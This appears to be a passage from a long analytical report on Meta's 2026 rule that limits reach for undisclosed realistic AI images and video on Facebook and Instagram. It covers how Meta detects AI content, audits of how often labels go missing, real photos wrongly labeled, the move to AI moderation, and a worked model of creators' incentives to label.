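Meta also said in 2024 that it was developing classifiers for content without markers. Two years later, its help page still attributed automatic labels only to signals in the file and added that "not all AI content contains the information needed to identify it". This suggests that Meta couldn't routinely identify AI content without such information, though it may well run classifiers today. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) recommended, among other things, that Meta invest in stronger detection tools, so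 the Board evidently considered the existing ones too weak.

Detection also depends on the type of media. In February 2025 Meta attributed its labels to "industry standard AI image indicators" or to people's own disclosures, which suggests that labels on video and audio still depended on creators. The spring 2026 help page adds reels to the posts that Meta might label after finding a signal, but it doesn't specify whether the signal has to be in the video itself. It also doesn't mention any automatic method specific to sound. A realistic AI voice reading a flood warning is probably harder for Meta to detect than an AI-generated picture of the flood, unless the audio has a mark that Meta can read.

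Meta's published counts don't show how many AI labels its software applies. Facebook displayed an "AI info" label on more than 360 million pieces of content during 29 days of October 2024, but Meta counted automatic labels together with those that creators had added. Separate counts would have shown how much the system depended on creators' honesty before the penalty existed.

### What appears on the post

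If Meta finds the value for a fully generated image, it puts a visible label on the picture of the flooded street. The photo of the dry street with added water carries the value for an edited image, so it might get only an entry in the options menu, although it is just as misleading.

When Meta moved the labels for edited content into the menu in September 2024, it also promised to show whether a post was labeled because Meta had found an industry signal or because the creator had disclosed the use of AI, according to techyes' *Facebook and Instagram are making AI labels less prominent on edited content*. Meta therefore has, or at least had, a way to tell the two kinds of label apart, and a creator's reach under the December rule may depend on that difference.

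### Whether an automatic label counts as disclosure

Before December, it hardly mattered who added the label to an image, but now the creator of the image of the flooded street must disclose that it was AI-generated. If the file contains the IPTC value and Meta labels the post automatically, has the creator met that duty?

The rule's wording suggests that Meta's own label is not enough to avoid the penalty. The penalty applies to "undisclosed" content, and a creator who wants to regain reach must "self-disclose" or ask for a review, according to the statement that Harrison Dupré quotes. Hutchinson also reads the rule this way, describing the affected posts as those that the creator has not "self-labeled". Instagram's notice before posting fits this reading too, since Meta would have less reason to prompt creators if its own label were enough.

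But the rule's stated purpose supports not limiting a post's reach once Meta has labeled it automatically. Meta wants viewers to know when something realistic came from AI, and an automatic label does that. Hiding the flooded street post from new viewers after labeling it would only put pressure on the creator, without protecting anyone from being fooled.

If automatic labels counted as disclosure, however, Meta would label posts with standard signals, and those posts would keep their reach. The penalty would then fall mainly on posts without such signals, where Meta's evidence is weakest. Creators could also leave all their labeling to Meta and avoid the penalty as long as the metadata survived.

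The statements that reporters quote don't say whether a post can lose recommendations when Meta labels it automatically but the creator doesn't. It seems more likely that it can, because "self-disclose" would be an odd word choice otherwise. Meta might have avoided this problem by asking creators of realistic posts to add a label before it applies one automatically, or by applying a label and treating the creator's silence as consent, but the quoted statements mention neither arrangement. Creators can avoid the uncertainty by adding the label themselves, which doesn't reduce their reach.

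### What triggers the penalty when the file has no signal

The quoted statements also don't explain what evidence Meta would need to "detect" AI-generated content and limit its reach when the file has no metadata or watermark that Meta can read. For example, the new rule would still apply to a screenshot of the flooded street image that has neither.

The most obvious way for Meta to detect an unlabeled AI-generated picture is with a classifier score. If Meta has already labeled one copy of the picture, its software could also recognize other copies by their appearance, even if they have lost their metadata. After the Biden video, the Oversight Board advised Meta to put the same label on all identical copies, according to Meta's summary. Meta could also act on user reports or send doubtful pictures to human reviewers. It hasn't said which of these methods can lead to a penalty, what classifier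 score would be high enough, or whether a person looks at the post first.

Meta also has to judge whether a picture looks real, which the source field doesn't record. That requires analyzing the picture itself, even if Meta relies on metadata to establish that AI made it. Meta hasn't described how it makes that judgment either.

Instagram's admission that its systems can be wrong doesn't show which detection method it uses, since a classifier can mistake a real photo for an AI one and a metadata reader can treat a photo with a trivial edit as a generated image. In September 2026, users complained of labels on photos they had edited with ordinary tools. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) does not establish whether Instagram was misreading metadata or using a detection model that was too broad.

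A creator who disputes a penalty based on a tag can open the file, find the tag and work out which program wrote it. If the penalty is based on a classifier score that Meta doesn't disclose, they can only insist that the photo is real and perhaps send the original.

### The notice before posting

The notice that Instagram and Edits show before publication depends on signals in the uploaded file. AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026) describes them as industry-standard signals, the kind Meta has read since 2024.

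The notice is most useful to someone who uploads the generator's original file, because they see it and can add the label to avoid the penalty. Someone who uploads a screenshot of the same image may see no notice, because the screenshot contains no signal, but could still lose reach later if Meta identifies the image in another way. Getting no notice doesn't mean that Meta has approved the post or that the post needs no label.

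A file with an AI signal doesn't always need a label. Cartoons are exempt, and so are portraits whose background someone has blurred. The creator still has to decide whether the picture could pass for a real photo.

Someone who prepares a reel in Edits before posting it to Facebook might see the warning there, but someone who uploads the flooded street scene directly to a Page apparently won't.

### The label for camera photos

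Instagram's "Captured with a camera" label relies on proof that a photo is real instead of signs that AI made it. This proof is easiest to get for photos people take in the Instagram app, because the app receives the image directly from the phone's camera.

Instagram needs outside evidence for pictures from other apps. At the end of 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri suggested that camera makers provide this by cryptographically signing images at capture, according to Tom's Guide's *Instagram says AI killed the curated feed*. C2PA already allows cameras to sign a manifest the same way AI companies do.

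Some phones now attach Content Credentials, the public name for C2PA data, to photos. In their announcement of the Pixel 10, Lynch and Hanna (2025) said that its camera app does this for every photo. The app also has the highest security rating that the C2PA's testing program currently defines. According to Google (2025), each photo gets a different key, so nobody can use the signatures to tell that two photos came from the same person.

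Camera certificates expire, so a program that checks a photo years later needs proof that the camera signed it while the certificate was still valid. Cameras usually provide this with a trusted timestamp from an online server, but they may be offline when they take the photo. The Pixel 10 can produce the timestamp on the phone instead.

Other services already show such records to users. Google Photos labels pictures taken with the Pixel 10's default settings "Media captured with a camera" and names the company or companies that signed the information. Meta hasn't said whether Instagram will accept the same credentials or which camera makers it will trust.

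A resident might photograph a real flood on the street with a Pixel 10. If she uploads the original to Instagram, and Instagram reads the credentials, her photo could qualify for the label. If she sends it to her sister in a chat app and the sister posts it, the credentials are probably gone, and Instagram may have no way to confirm that the photo is real. The same applies to pictures from older phones and most existing cameras, which don't attach signed credentials.

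A missing camera label is therefore not evidence of AI. YouTube, which has a label with the same name, tells viewers that its absence doesn't mean someone altered the sound or picture. Instagram users may still assume so as the label becomes common.

The label's presence is better evidence, but it has a weakness too. Someone can display the AI-made flood on a good monitor and photograph the screen. The camera did capture that image, so it signs it like any other photo. YouTube calls this "air-gapping" and expects camera makers to get better at detecting it, though it warns that their methods may vary in quality for now. Someone can also point Instagram's in-app camera at the same monitor.

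## How often the labels are missing or wrong

Meta publishes figures on how many AI labels people see, but not on how often labels are missing or wrong. The best evidence on missing labels comes from journalists who post AI-made pictures and videos and check which ones the platforms label. Most of the evidence on wrong labels comes from photographers who complain when a real photo is labeled as AI.

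### AI posts that got no label

Over three weeks in the autumn of 2025, Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta of Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labeled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labeled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos.

Meta and Google regularly missed content from their own generators. Those posts should be the easiest to catch, because the same company controls what the generator writes into the file and what the platform looks for. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who co-founded a deepfake detection company, took the results to mean that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Meta declined to comment on the record. Like Pinterest and TikTok, it provided background information, did not dispute the findings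 and described labeling as a work in progress that would improve.

For its second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram labeled a larger share than in the autumn. The last column of the table comes from IPTC's analysis of the results.

| Platform | AI posts labeled, March 2026 | Whose files it recognized |
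|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | OpenAI's and Google's, not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score, though each recognized a different two of the three generators. That suggests about a third of the posts came from each company. If Instagram's 105 images were split the same way, about 35 came from Meta's own generator, and Instagram labeled at most 15 of those. Instagram apparently doesn't read C2PA manifests, which would explain why it missed Google's and OpenAI's images, but not why it missed more than half of Meta's.

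The device used for the upload also affected the outcome, perhaps because some phones or apps rewrite the file. Indicator compared the process to a slot machine. It also found that Meta didn't seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai, although Meta sits on the C2PA's steering committee. LinkedIn looks for C2PA data, so it found none in Meta's files.

That same month, the Oversight Board said it was concerned by reports that Meta labeled only a portion of its own tools' output. The Board relied on other people's findings and did not measure this itself. It also said more broadly that Meta's methods are "not robust or comprehensive enough" for the speed at which misinformation spreads in a war, as Weatherbed reports in The Verge.

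In August 2026 Indicator tested the detectors that AI companies offer for their own output. It found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one. A platform that used these tools when metadata was missing would have few to choose from, and most would fail against someone trying to evade them.

### No comparable figure for Facebook

Neither labeling audit included Facebook, and nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for it. Platforms including Facebook had promised to show viewers the markers in AI videos. In a smaller test, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), only one of the eight apps told users that the video wasn't real. According to *Platform Transparency Falters*, that app was YouTube, and it buried the notice. Because the test used a single video, it shows that labeling can fail on almost all of the apps at once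 but doesn't measure how often it fails.

Instagram's 14% is the obvious estimate for Facebook because both apps follow the same policy, but Facebook's actual rate could be higher or lower. The audit used well-known generators from companies that have promised to mark their output. Pages that want to hide their use of AI can avoid those marks, so Facebook may catch even less of what they post.

A missing label doesn't prove that the platform failed to detect AI content. Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. Facebook could in principle recognize an AI picture, show no label and still stop recommending it. The December penalty depends on detection, which the audits didn't measure because they counted labels, and nobody outside Meta can see how often Facebook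 detects AI content without labeling it.

Meta may also recognize one copy of a fake but leave others unlabeled. In its June 2025 ruling on election audio from Iraqi Kurdistan, the Oversight Board called Meta's failure to label every copy automatically "incoherent and unjustifiable" (Euronews, 2025). The Board also worried that Meta relied on third parties to assess likely fakes, and thought Meta should have that expertise in-house. Uneven treatment of copies is a bigger problem under the new rule, because one Page could lose reach for a clip that other Pages keep spreading.

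### Real photos that got a label

The complaints of 2024 started soon after Meta introduced the "Made with AI" label. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) showed a photo of the Galata Tower in Istanbul from which someone had removed a speck of dust with Generative Fill, a Photoshop tool that replaces a selected area with AI-made pixels. Instagram labeled the whole picture. The photographer Peter Yan publicly asked Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head, why his real photo of Mount Fuji had the label. In *Meta is incorrectly marking real photos as ‘Made by AI’*, Vasani reported more cases, including a picture by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, and a picture of a cricket team.

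The same edit could be labeled or not depending on the tool used. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) reported that erasing a trash can with Generative Fill triggered the label, but erasing it with Photoshop's Content-Aware Fill did not. Generative tools also differed from one another. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) reported that Generative Remove did not trigger the label. Adobe explained that the tool was still in early access and would attach Content Credentials once it became generally available, so photographers could start getting labels without changing how they worked.

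TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'* quotes Mosseri's explanation that "people are doing benign things in Photoshop that are technically using AI". Instagram was basing the label on the file's metadata. Griffin (2024) reported in The Independent that Meta was "evaluating" its approach by 26 June 2024, and the new wording followed within a week. Lawler's *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’* reports that Adobe, whose programs wrote the metadata, thought only wholly AI-made images should get such a label.

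The likely cause is that the tag records that a tool was used, not how much it generated, so removing a dust speck leaves the same mark as adding a second tower. Metadata has since become more detailed. According to an Adobe help page, the company's programs may now record the application, the AI model, the time, and whether AI generated the content or only modified it, but the page doesn't list the size of the change. The programs attach this data automatically when someone uses a generative tool, and under new laws users can't switch it off for content that qualifies. A larger number of lightly edited photos will therefore reach Facebook with a signal in the file, and the exemption for minor edits will matter more often.

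Complaints returned in September 2026. A report in The Verge, summarized by gen-ai.news, described "AI Content" labels on pictures whose owners had used no generative AI. Some had only removed a background with the design program Canva, which at least one designer had reported as a trigger in June 2024. Software can remove a background without generating anything, by identifying the subject's pixels and deleting the rest. Meanwhile, AI-generated images went unlabeled.

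The summary includes no explanation from Meta. If a tag in the file triggered the label, as in 2024, a photographer can avoid the label by switching tools. Switching tools may not help if a classifier triggered it, and that matters more now that a wrong detection can reduce a creator's reach.

### How many flagged posts are innocent

Indicator's audits included only posts with AI content, so they measured missed posts but could not measure false alarms. Nobody outside Meta knows the false alarm rate. The illustrative figures below show why even a low rate can produce many wrong penalties.

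Suppose people publish 1,000 posts, of which 100 contain realistic AI content that needs a label. The other 900 are real photos, cartoons or pictures with minor edits, which need no label. Detection software catches 30% of the 100, a little less than the overall rate in the first audit, so it correctly flags 30 posts and misses 70. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 900, which is 9 posts. Of the 39 flagged posts, 23% therefore need no label, even though the software wrongly flags only 1% of such posts.

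The share changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flagged posts that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 9 | 23% |
| Detection catches 60% | 60 | 9 | 13% |
| Detection catches 14%, as on Instagram in March 2026 | 14 | 9 | 39% |
| It wrongly flags 3% of innocent posts | 30 | 27 | 47% |
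| It wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent posts | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| Only 20 of the 1,000 posts need a label | 6 | 10 | 62% |
| 500 of the 1,000 posts need a label | 150 | 5 | 3% |

(The counts are rounded to whole posts, the percentages are not based on the rounded counts.)

If Meta caught twice as many AI-generated posts, the share of flagged posts that are not AI-generated would fall from 23% to 13%. If it instead cut false alarms by 90%, that share would fall to 3%. So to avoid punishing the wrong people, Meta should reduce false alarms first, even though public criticism has mostly been about missed posts.

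The share of posts that are AI-generated matters just as much. Software that does well on Pages full of AI-generated images of villages would do badly on wedding photographers' posts, where almost everything it flagged would be a real photo. A single accuracy figure for all of Facebook would not show this difference.

The example also assumes that errors are random, and they probably aren't. If every innocent post had an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag, a photographer who posted 200 pictures a year would have an 87% chance of getting at least one. But if the errors come from a tag that one editing tool writes, a photographer who uses that tool on every picture gets many wrong flags, while one who avoids it gets none. Meta's software could then classify the photographer who uses the tool as someone who repeatedly leaves off labels.

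Missed posts cluster in the same way. If Meta depends on metadata, it could miss every unlabeled AI post from a Page that strips the metadata from all its posts. If Meta instead had an independent 30% chance of catching each post, it would have a 97% chance of catching the Page at least once in ten unlabeled AI posts, and the rule would be a serious threat to habitual offenders.

### Enforcement with fewer human reviewers

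Creators can ask for a review of a wrong flag, so how many errors stand depends partly on who reviews them. Meta hasn't said whether people or software will handle disputes over AI labels, but it has been shifting the rest of its moderation from people to software. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported in March 2026 that Meta would cut back on the outside firms that supply human moderators. In June the Financial Times reported that large language models had replaced about half of human review requests in 2025. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

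Some Meta staff objected to the speed of the shift from human reviewers to AI moderation. They told the Financial Times that the models had blocked or hidden harmless content, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The models had learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If Meta keeps fewer people to decide appeals, it will also have fewer new decisions to train on, which could matter for a rule this new.

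The Guardian published a harsher account on 25 November 2026, a week before Facebook announced the labeling change. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. One employee went to raise problems with particular teams and found that the whole team no longer existed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026). The unnamed employees said the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and often remove content that should stay up.

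They also described appeals as harder to win. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes an employee as saying that even people who know someone at Meta have trouble reaching anyone who can help. That is worrying for a photographer with an unusual case, such as a restored portrait, because software is most likely to get those cases wrong.

The Guardian's report also cited Repro Uncensored, an outside group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the 2025 monthly rate. The group can only record cases it learns about, so some of the increase may come from more people reporting to it, and the takedowns it records aren't necessarily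 mistakes.

Meta called claims of politically motivated enforcement "baseless" and pointed out that users can appeal. It also cited tests in which its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. According to The Decoder, Meta expects language models to handle satire and changing slang better than its older classifiers did, and to cover more languages.

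Both sides could be right. Meta gave a relative figure without the underlying rate, so its software might make 87 mistakes per 1,000 decisions where humans make 100, or 8.7 where they make 10. The employees worried about scale, because software works much faster than people. If the 13% reduction applies to each decision, a system that makes 15% more decisions than the humans did will make about as many mistakes in total, and one that makes twice as many decisions will make 74% more. An average can also hide poor results in particular languages. Meta ran these tests on posts that break its content rules, so they don't show how well its software can tell whether a post shows a real flood or an AI-generated one.

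Futurism's reporting also raises doubts about what Meta does after it learns of a problem. Besides the videos of physical child abuse, Harrison Dupré cites the site's findings on realistic AI videos of coaches inappropriately touching young athletes. Futurism reported that Meta refused to remove them when users complained. Meta didn't need better detection in those cases, because users had already pointed to the videos. Her December article includes no reply from Meta about them, though it notes the company's defense that AI has helped its moderation. Meta may be more willing to limit a post's reach than to remove it, since that is a milder step. But people who report an unlabeled AI video to Facebook can't assume that the company will act on it.

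## What limited reach means, and when it pays to label

When Meta acts on an unlabeled post, the creator loses the viewers who don't follow the account. For example, a Page with 20,000 followers might post an AI-made picture of a lighthouse in a storm without a label, even though the picture is realistic enough to need one. Facebook recommends the picture for a few hours, until Meta detects that it was made with AI.

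According to InternetUA, the creator gets a notification in the Facebook app that Facebook can't recommend the picture to followers of other accounts without an AI label. In the statement Hutchinson quotes, Facebook promises to tell creators that their reach "is limited", so the limit apparently already applies when they're notified. Facebook doesn't mention a grace period.

According to KBY Technologies, which cites Meta's policy page, an unlabeled post stops appearing in Explore, Reels suggestions and Feed recommendations. Explore is part of Instagram, so on Facebook that leaves suggested reels and Feed posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Facebook's 2020 recommendation guidelines also counted suggestions of Pages to follow as recommendations. A limit on one picture wouldn't affect those suggestions, but a limit on the whole Page presumably would.

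The 20,000 followers can still see the lighthouse post. If a follower shares it, that follower's friends probably can too, because they would be seeing a friend's post rather than a recommendation. Meta hasn't explained how the limit treats shares. If shares are exempt, an alarming picture could still reach many people without being recommended.

### Adding the label or asking for a review

Adding the label is the quicker way to lift the limit. Meta promises only that the post becomes "eligible" again, meaning Facebook may recommend it. The lighthouse picture still has to rank above newer posts, and Meta doesn't offer to make up for the lost views.

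A creator who thinks Meta is wrong can ask for a review instead, and a successful review restores eligibility without a label. Instagram says it processes most reviews quickly. The technology site Thurrott said most take a few days, according to KBY Technologies, which advises readers to treat the timing as an estimate. Neither statement is specific to Facebook. A wait of a few days matters more for a post about last night's storm than for a decision about an account, because the post may have had most of its audience by then.

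Meta's quoted statements don't cover what happens after a failed review. The creator can presumably still add the label. It's less clear whether Meta would still rule on the original flag if the creator added the label during the review to regain reach.

### Limits on the whole account

A creator who keeps leaving labels off can lose recommendations for their entire profile or Page. Meta hasn't published how many posts that takes, over what period it counts them or how long the limit lasts. Facebook says "repeatedly" and EconoTimes says "multiple infractions", and either could mean two posts or twenty. KBY Technologies points out that Meta also hasn't said how many accounts it expects to affect.

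If creators knew that Facebook acted on the third unlabeled post in a month, some would allow themselves two, which is a reason to keep the number secret. But the secrecy also affects people trying to comply. A photographer who has been wrongly flagged once can't tell whether the next flag will limit the reach of that post alone or of everything she posts.

It also matters which posts Meta counts as violations. If a creator wins a review, the post clearly shouldn't count. If the creator instead adds the label an hour after the notice, Meta could count the post or not, and that choice would do a lot to determine whether the rule works.

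The limit on Pages that lack a required "AI-generated Page" label applies even without repeated violations. It ends when the owner adds the label, which takes a minute.

### How much viewing comes from recommendations

How much limited reach hurts a creator depends on how many of their views come from people who don't follow the account. Meta's quarterly *Widely Viewed Content Report* describes what people in the United States see in the Facebook Feed. In a companion guide, Meta explains that it divides Feed views into posts from friends, posts from groups the viewer has joined, posts from public accounts the viewer follows, unconnected posts (recommendations) and everything else. Some posts fit several categories, so Meta assigns each to the first one that applies, going from the most common category to the least. Recommendations come first in that order, so they must make up at least a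 fifth of Feed views.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in April 2024 that recommendations made up about 30% of the posts in the Facebook Feed, double the share of a couple of years before. On Instagram, the share was more than half. Meta has kept promoting recommended video since then, so the Facebook figure has probably risen.

These are averages over everything people see, including photos from relatives. A Page that mostly posts reels and has few followers may get nine-tenths of its views from recommendations, while a village football club may get almost none. Creators can find their own share in Facebook's statistics, which separate views by followers from views by non-followers.

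In these averages, Meta also counts a reel as viewed even if the person never watches it, and leaves out ads and everyone outside the United States. If people scroll past strangers' posts faster than their friends', recommendations account for a smaller share of attention than of views.

Losing any one post makes hardly any difference to viewers. The lighthouse picture could lose half its audience and only the person who posted it would notice. Meta stresses that two people seldom see the same things in their Feeds, and the 20 most-viewed web domains together made up only about 0.3% of US Feed views in the first quarter of 2026.

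### What creators are paid for

Facebook paid creators $3 billion in 2025, according to Net Influencer. Its Content Monetization program pays for reels, Stories, photos and text posts. Facebook bases the approximate payout on "qualified views", which exclude repeat views and views shorter than five seconds. Watch time also affects the amount.

A creator paid this way loses money when Facebook stops recommending their posts. Suppose a Page earns $600 a month and gets half its qualified views from people who don't follow it. A month without recommendations would cost it about $300, or less if followers watch for longer than strangers. It would also gain few new followers that month, which would reduce its later income.

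On present evidence, followers' views of an unlabeled lighthouse post still earn money. Facebook doesn't pay for views of content that breaks its monetization policies, but it hasn't said that omitting an AI label breaks them. Facebook says unlabeled posts lose recommendations under the December rule, and it doesn't mention payment. The Oversight Board's case about the Israel-Iran post supports this reading, since the Page could still earn money through Stars while the label was missing. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* says the August rule for AI personas could hurt monetization by reducing reach.

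Newcomers have the most to lose. Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026), a program announced in March, is for creators who are established elsewhere but new to Facebook or returning to it. It guarantees them three months of pay for posting eligible reels, at $1,000 a month for those with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube and $3,000 for those with more than a million. It also gives those reels extra reach. Yair Livne, a Meta vice president quoted by Net Influencer, said the program responded to creators' worry that building a community on Facebook from scratch would be "a hard road".

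Someone who joins with a million followers on TikTok and 300 on Facebook depends on recommendations for nearly every Facebook view. The guaranteed pay would partly offset the loss for three months, unless Meta decides that reels it won't recommend are also ineligible for the pay.

### The creator's choice as a formula

A creator who cares only about views has to weigh what a label costs against what the penalty costs, allowing for the chance that Meta never notices. Four quantities are enough for a rough version:

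- p is the chance that Meta detects the unlabeled post.
- r is the share of the post's views that would come from recommendations.
- d is the share of those recommended views that the post has already had when Meta catches it.
- c is the share of all the post's views that a label would cost, because some viewers react to it by scrolling on.

If Meta catches the post, the creator loses the recommended views still to come, which are r × (1 − d) of the total. That happens with probability p, so the expected loss from leaving the label off is p × r × (1 − d). Ignoring account limits for now, labeling pays when

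c < p × r × (1 − d)

Suppose the lighthouse picture would get 10,000 views, half of them from recommendations, and Meta has a 30% chance of catching it after half its views. If caught, the picture loses the remaining 2,500 recommended views. The expected loss is 30% of that, or 750 views, which is 7.5% of the total. The creator does better with a label if labeling would lose the picture fewer than 750 views.

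These values are illustrative. Nobody outside Meta knows p or d for Facebook, and r varies from Page to Page. The table changes one value at a time.

| Assumption | Labeling pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| p = 0.3, r = 0.5, d = 0.5 | 7.5% of views |
| Meta catches 60% of unlabeled posts | 15% |
| Meta catches 14% | 3.5% |
| 90% of views come from recommendations | 13.5% |
| 30% of views come from recommendations | 4.5% |
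| Meta catches the post at once (d = 0) | 15% |
| Meta catches it after 90% of its recommended views | 1.5% |

The 14% row uses the share of AI images that Instagram labeled in March. The chance may have been lower for video. In its Israel-Iran case, the Oversight Board found that a video got the standard "AI info" label only if the creator disclosed it or somebody escalated it to Meta's Content Policy team. Unless Meta had added automatic detection for video since then, a creator who didn't disclose an AI video faced little risk. If p is 2% and the other values stay the same, labeling is worthwhile only if it reduces views by less than 0.5%.

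The threshold can never be higher than r, because even if Meta caught every unlabeled post immediately, the creator would lose only the recommended views. That loss is enough to make labeling worthwhile for a Page that posts pictures of lighthouses, but it may not be for one that posts AI-made veterans asking for birthday wishes, where much of the response depends on people believing the veterans are real. If a label would reduce that Page's views by 60% and recommendations bring in 50%, the Page gets more views without a label even under perfect enforcement.

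Taking away payment as well would raise the ceiling, because the creator would also stop earning from followers' views and so could lose all earnings still to come. With the values above, the threshold would double to 15%, assuming follower views arrive at the same pace as recommended ones.

### Catching a post late, and labeling it late

The speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy. Doubling the detection rate from 30% to 60% doubles the threshold, and so does catching posts immediately instead of after they have had half their views. Many posts get most of their views in the first day or two, so a system that took two days to reach the right answer would do well in an audit of labels but do little to deter anyone. A slow check of a picture with no metadata could have this problem.

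The formula assumes that a post Meta has caught gets no more recommendations, but the creator can restore them by adding the label, which weakens the penalty further. Suppose the label would reduce the lighthouse post's views by 5%. A creator who adds it at the start loses 500 of 10,000 views. One who waits for Meta's notice and labels within minutes loses 5% of only the 5,000 views still to come, or 250 views. Because Meta notices in only 30% of cases, the expected loss from waiting is 75 views.

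In this example, the creator does better by waiting to label the post if the label has any downside, because they can in effect use the unlabeled version until Meta objects.

In practice, the interruption reduces the picture's views somewhat, because the creator may be asleep when the notice arrives, or the ranking software may have switched to recommending other posts. If the pause permanently removes a fifth of the picture's remaining recommended views, labeling from the start is worthwhile when the label reduces views by less than about 1.7%, well below 7.5%.

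Meta has a decent reason for making the remedy this easy. Many people who leave off a label will have forgotten it or never heard of the rule, and Facebook apparently doesn't warn them before they post. A fixed penalty, such as a week without recommendations, would treat them the same as people who leave the label off deliberately and hope not to be noticed. The account limit separates the two groups because only the second keeps posting without labels after the first notice.

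### What account limits add

Meta hasn't published the terms of its account limits, so the terms in this example are invented. A Page posts one unlabeled AI picture a day. After Meta catches three of them, Facebook stops recommending anything from the Page for 30 days, and then the count starts again.

With a 30% chance of detection, the third catch comes after ten days on average, so the whole cycle lasts 40 days. During the first ten days, the Page loses a quarter of a picture's views for each of the three catches, or 0.75 of one picture's total. During the next 30, it loses half the views of every picture, or 15 pictures' worth. Over the full 40 days, the Page loses 39% of its views.

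| Chance of detection | Threshold without an account limit | With a 30-day limit after three catches |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5% | 39% |
| 5% | 1.25% | 17.5% |

An account limit can make up for weak detection in a way that a penalty on single posts can't. At the 5% detection rate in the bottom row, Meta misses 19 posts out of 20, so a creator who thinks about one post at a time can ignore the rule. But a daily poster will still reach three catches in about two months, which matters to a creator who is thinking about the whole Page.

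It won't do so for a Page that strips the metadata from every file, if that makes Meta miss all of its posts.

The length of the limit matters just as much. KBY Technologies describes the same two remedies, a label or a review, for posts and for profiles. If a Page could get its reach back after two days by labeling its three pictures, the threshold in the example would be about 15% instead of 39%. And if pictures that the creator labels after the notice don't count toward the limit, a Page that always responds promptly would never trigger it, and waiting for the notice would remain the best strategy indefinitely.

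Account limits also matter more to people who value their accounts more. A cook who has spent six years building a Page has a much stronger reason to avoid 30 days without recommendations than a spammer who runs 40 Pages and can start another tomorrow.

### Whether a label costs any reach

Meta's position is that c has no reason to be large. KBY Technologies quotes Instagram as stating that it "does not penalize content on the basis of an AI label". If c were zero, labeling would be worthwhile whenever Meta had any chance of detecting the post.

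But labeled posts can still reach fewer people without Meta breaking its promise, which covers only how its software treats the label itself. Facebook recommends posts based on how likely people are to watch, like and comment on them. If some viewers see "AI content" above the lighthouse and scroll past, the picture gets less engagement than it would have without the label, and Facebook recommends it less.

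So c depends on viewers, and experiments on how people react to AI labels are the best guide to its size. It will vary by post. Someone who enjoys a picture of a cottage for its colors may not care how it was made, but a label on what looks like a news photo removes most of the reason to look at it. For creators whose audience follows them for their skill with AI tools, c could even be negative.

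Creators will act on what they believe c to be, and many believe that platforms secretly limit the reach of labeled posts. Meta could test this by comparing the reach of similar posts with and without labels and publishing the result. Until it does, creators have only Meta's word, and if enough of them doubt it, posts will go unlabeled even when the formula favors labeling.

### The creator who did nothing wrong

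Now suppose the lighthouse picture is a real photograph. The photographer removed a speck of dust with an AI tool and posted it without a label, which the exemption for minor edits allows. Meta flags it anyway, after it has had 1,000 of the 5,000 recommended views it would otherwise have received.

She asks for a review, which takes three days. The picture would have had another 3,000 recommended views in that time. If those views don't come back afterward, she has lost 30% of her total audience even though she won the review.

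She could instead label the photograph as AI-generated, though it isn't, and regain her eligibility at once. If about 8,000 views are still to come and the label reduces them by 5%, she loses 400 views, far fewer than she would lose while waiting for Meta to agree that the photograph is real.

Many photographers would refuse, as the anger over "Made with AI" in 2024 suggests. A photojournalist who put an AI label on a real news picture would probably lose her clients' trust. But a hobbyist or a small hotel might well accept the label, and viewers would then see a real photo labeled as AI, which defeats the rule's purpose. In Meta's records, the accepted flag would look the same as a correct detection. If Meta measures its accuracy by how many flags creators dispute, it will overestimate that accuracy.

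Accepting the mistaken flag could also hurt the photographer later, if Meta counts late labels toward an account limit. Meta needs to count them to stop people from waiting for a notice before they label, but doing so would also penalize her for accepting a mistaken flag. Faster reviews would ease this conflict more than any change to the count, because she would have less reason to accept the flag.

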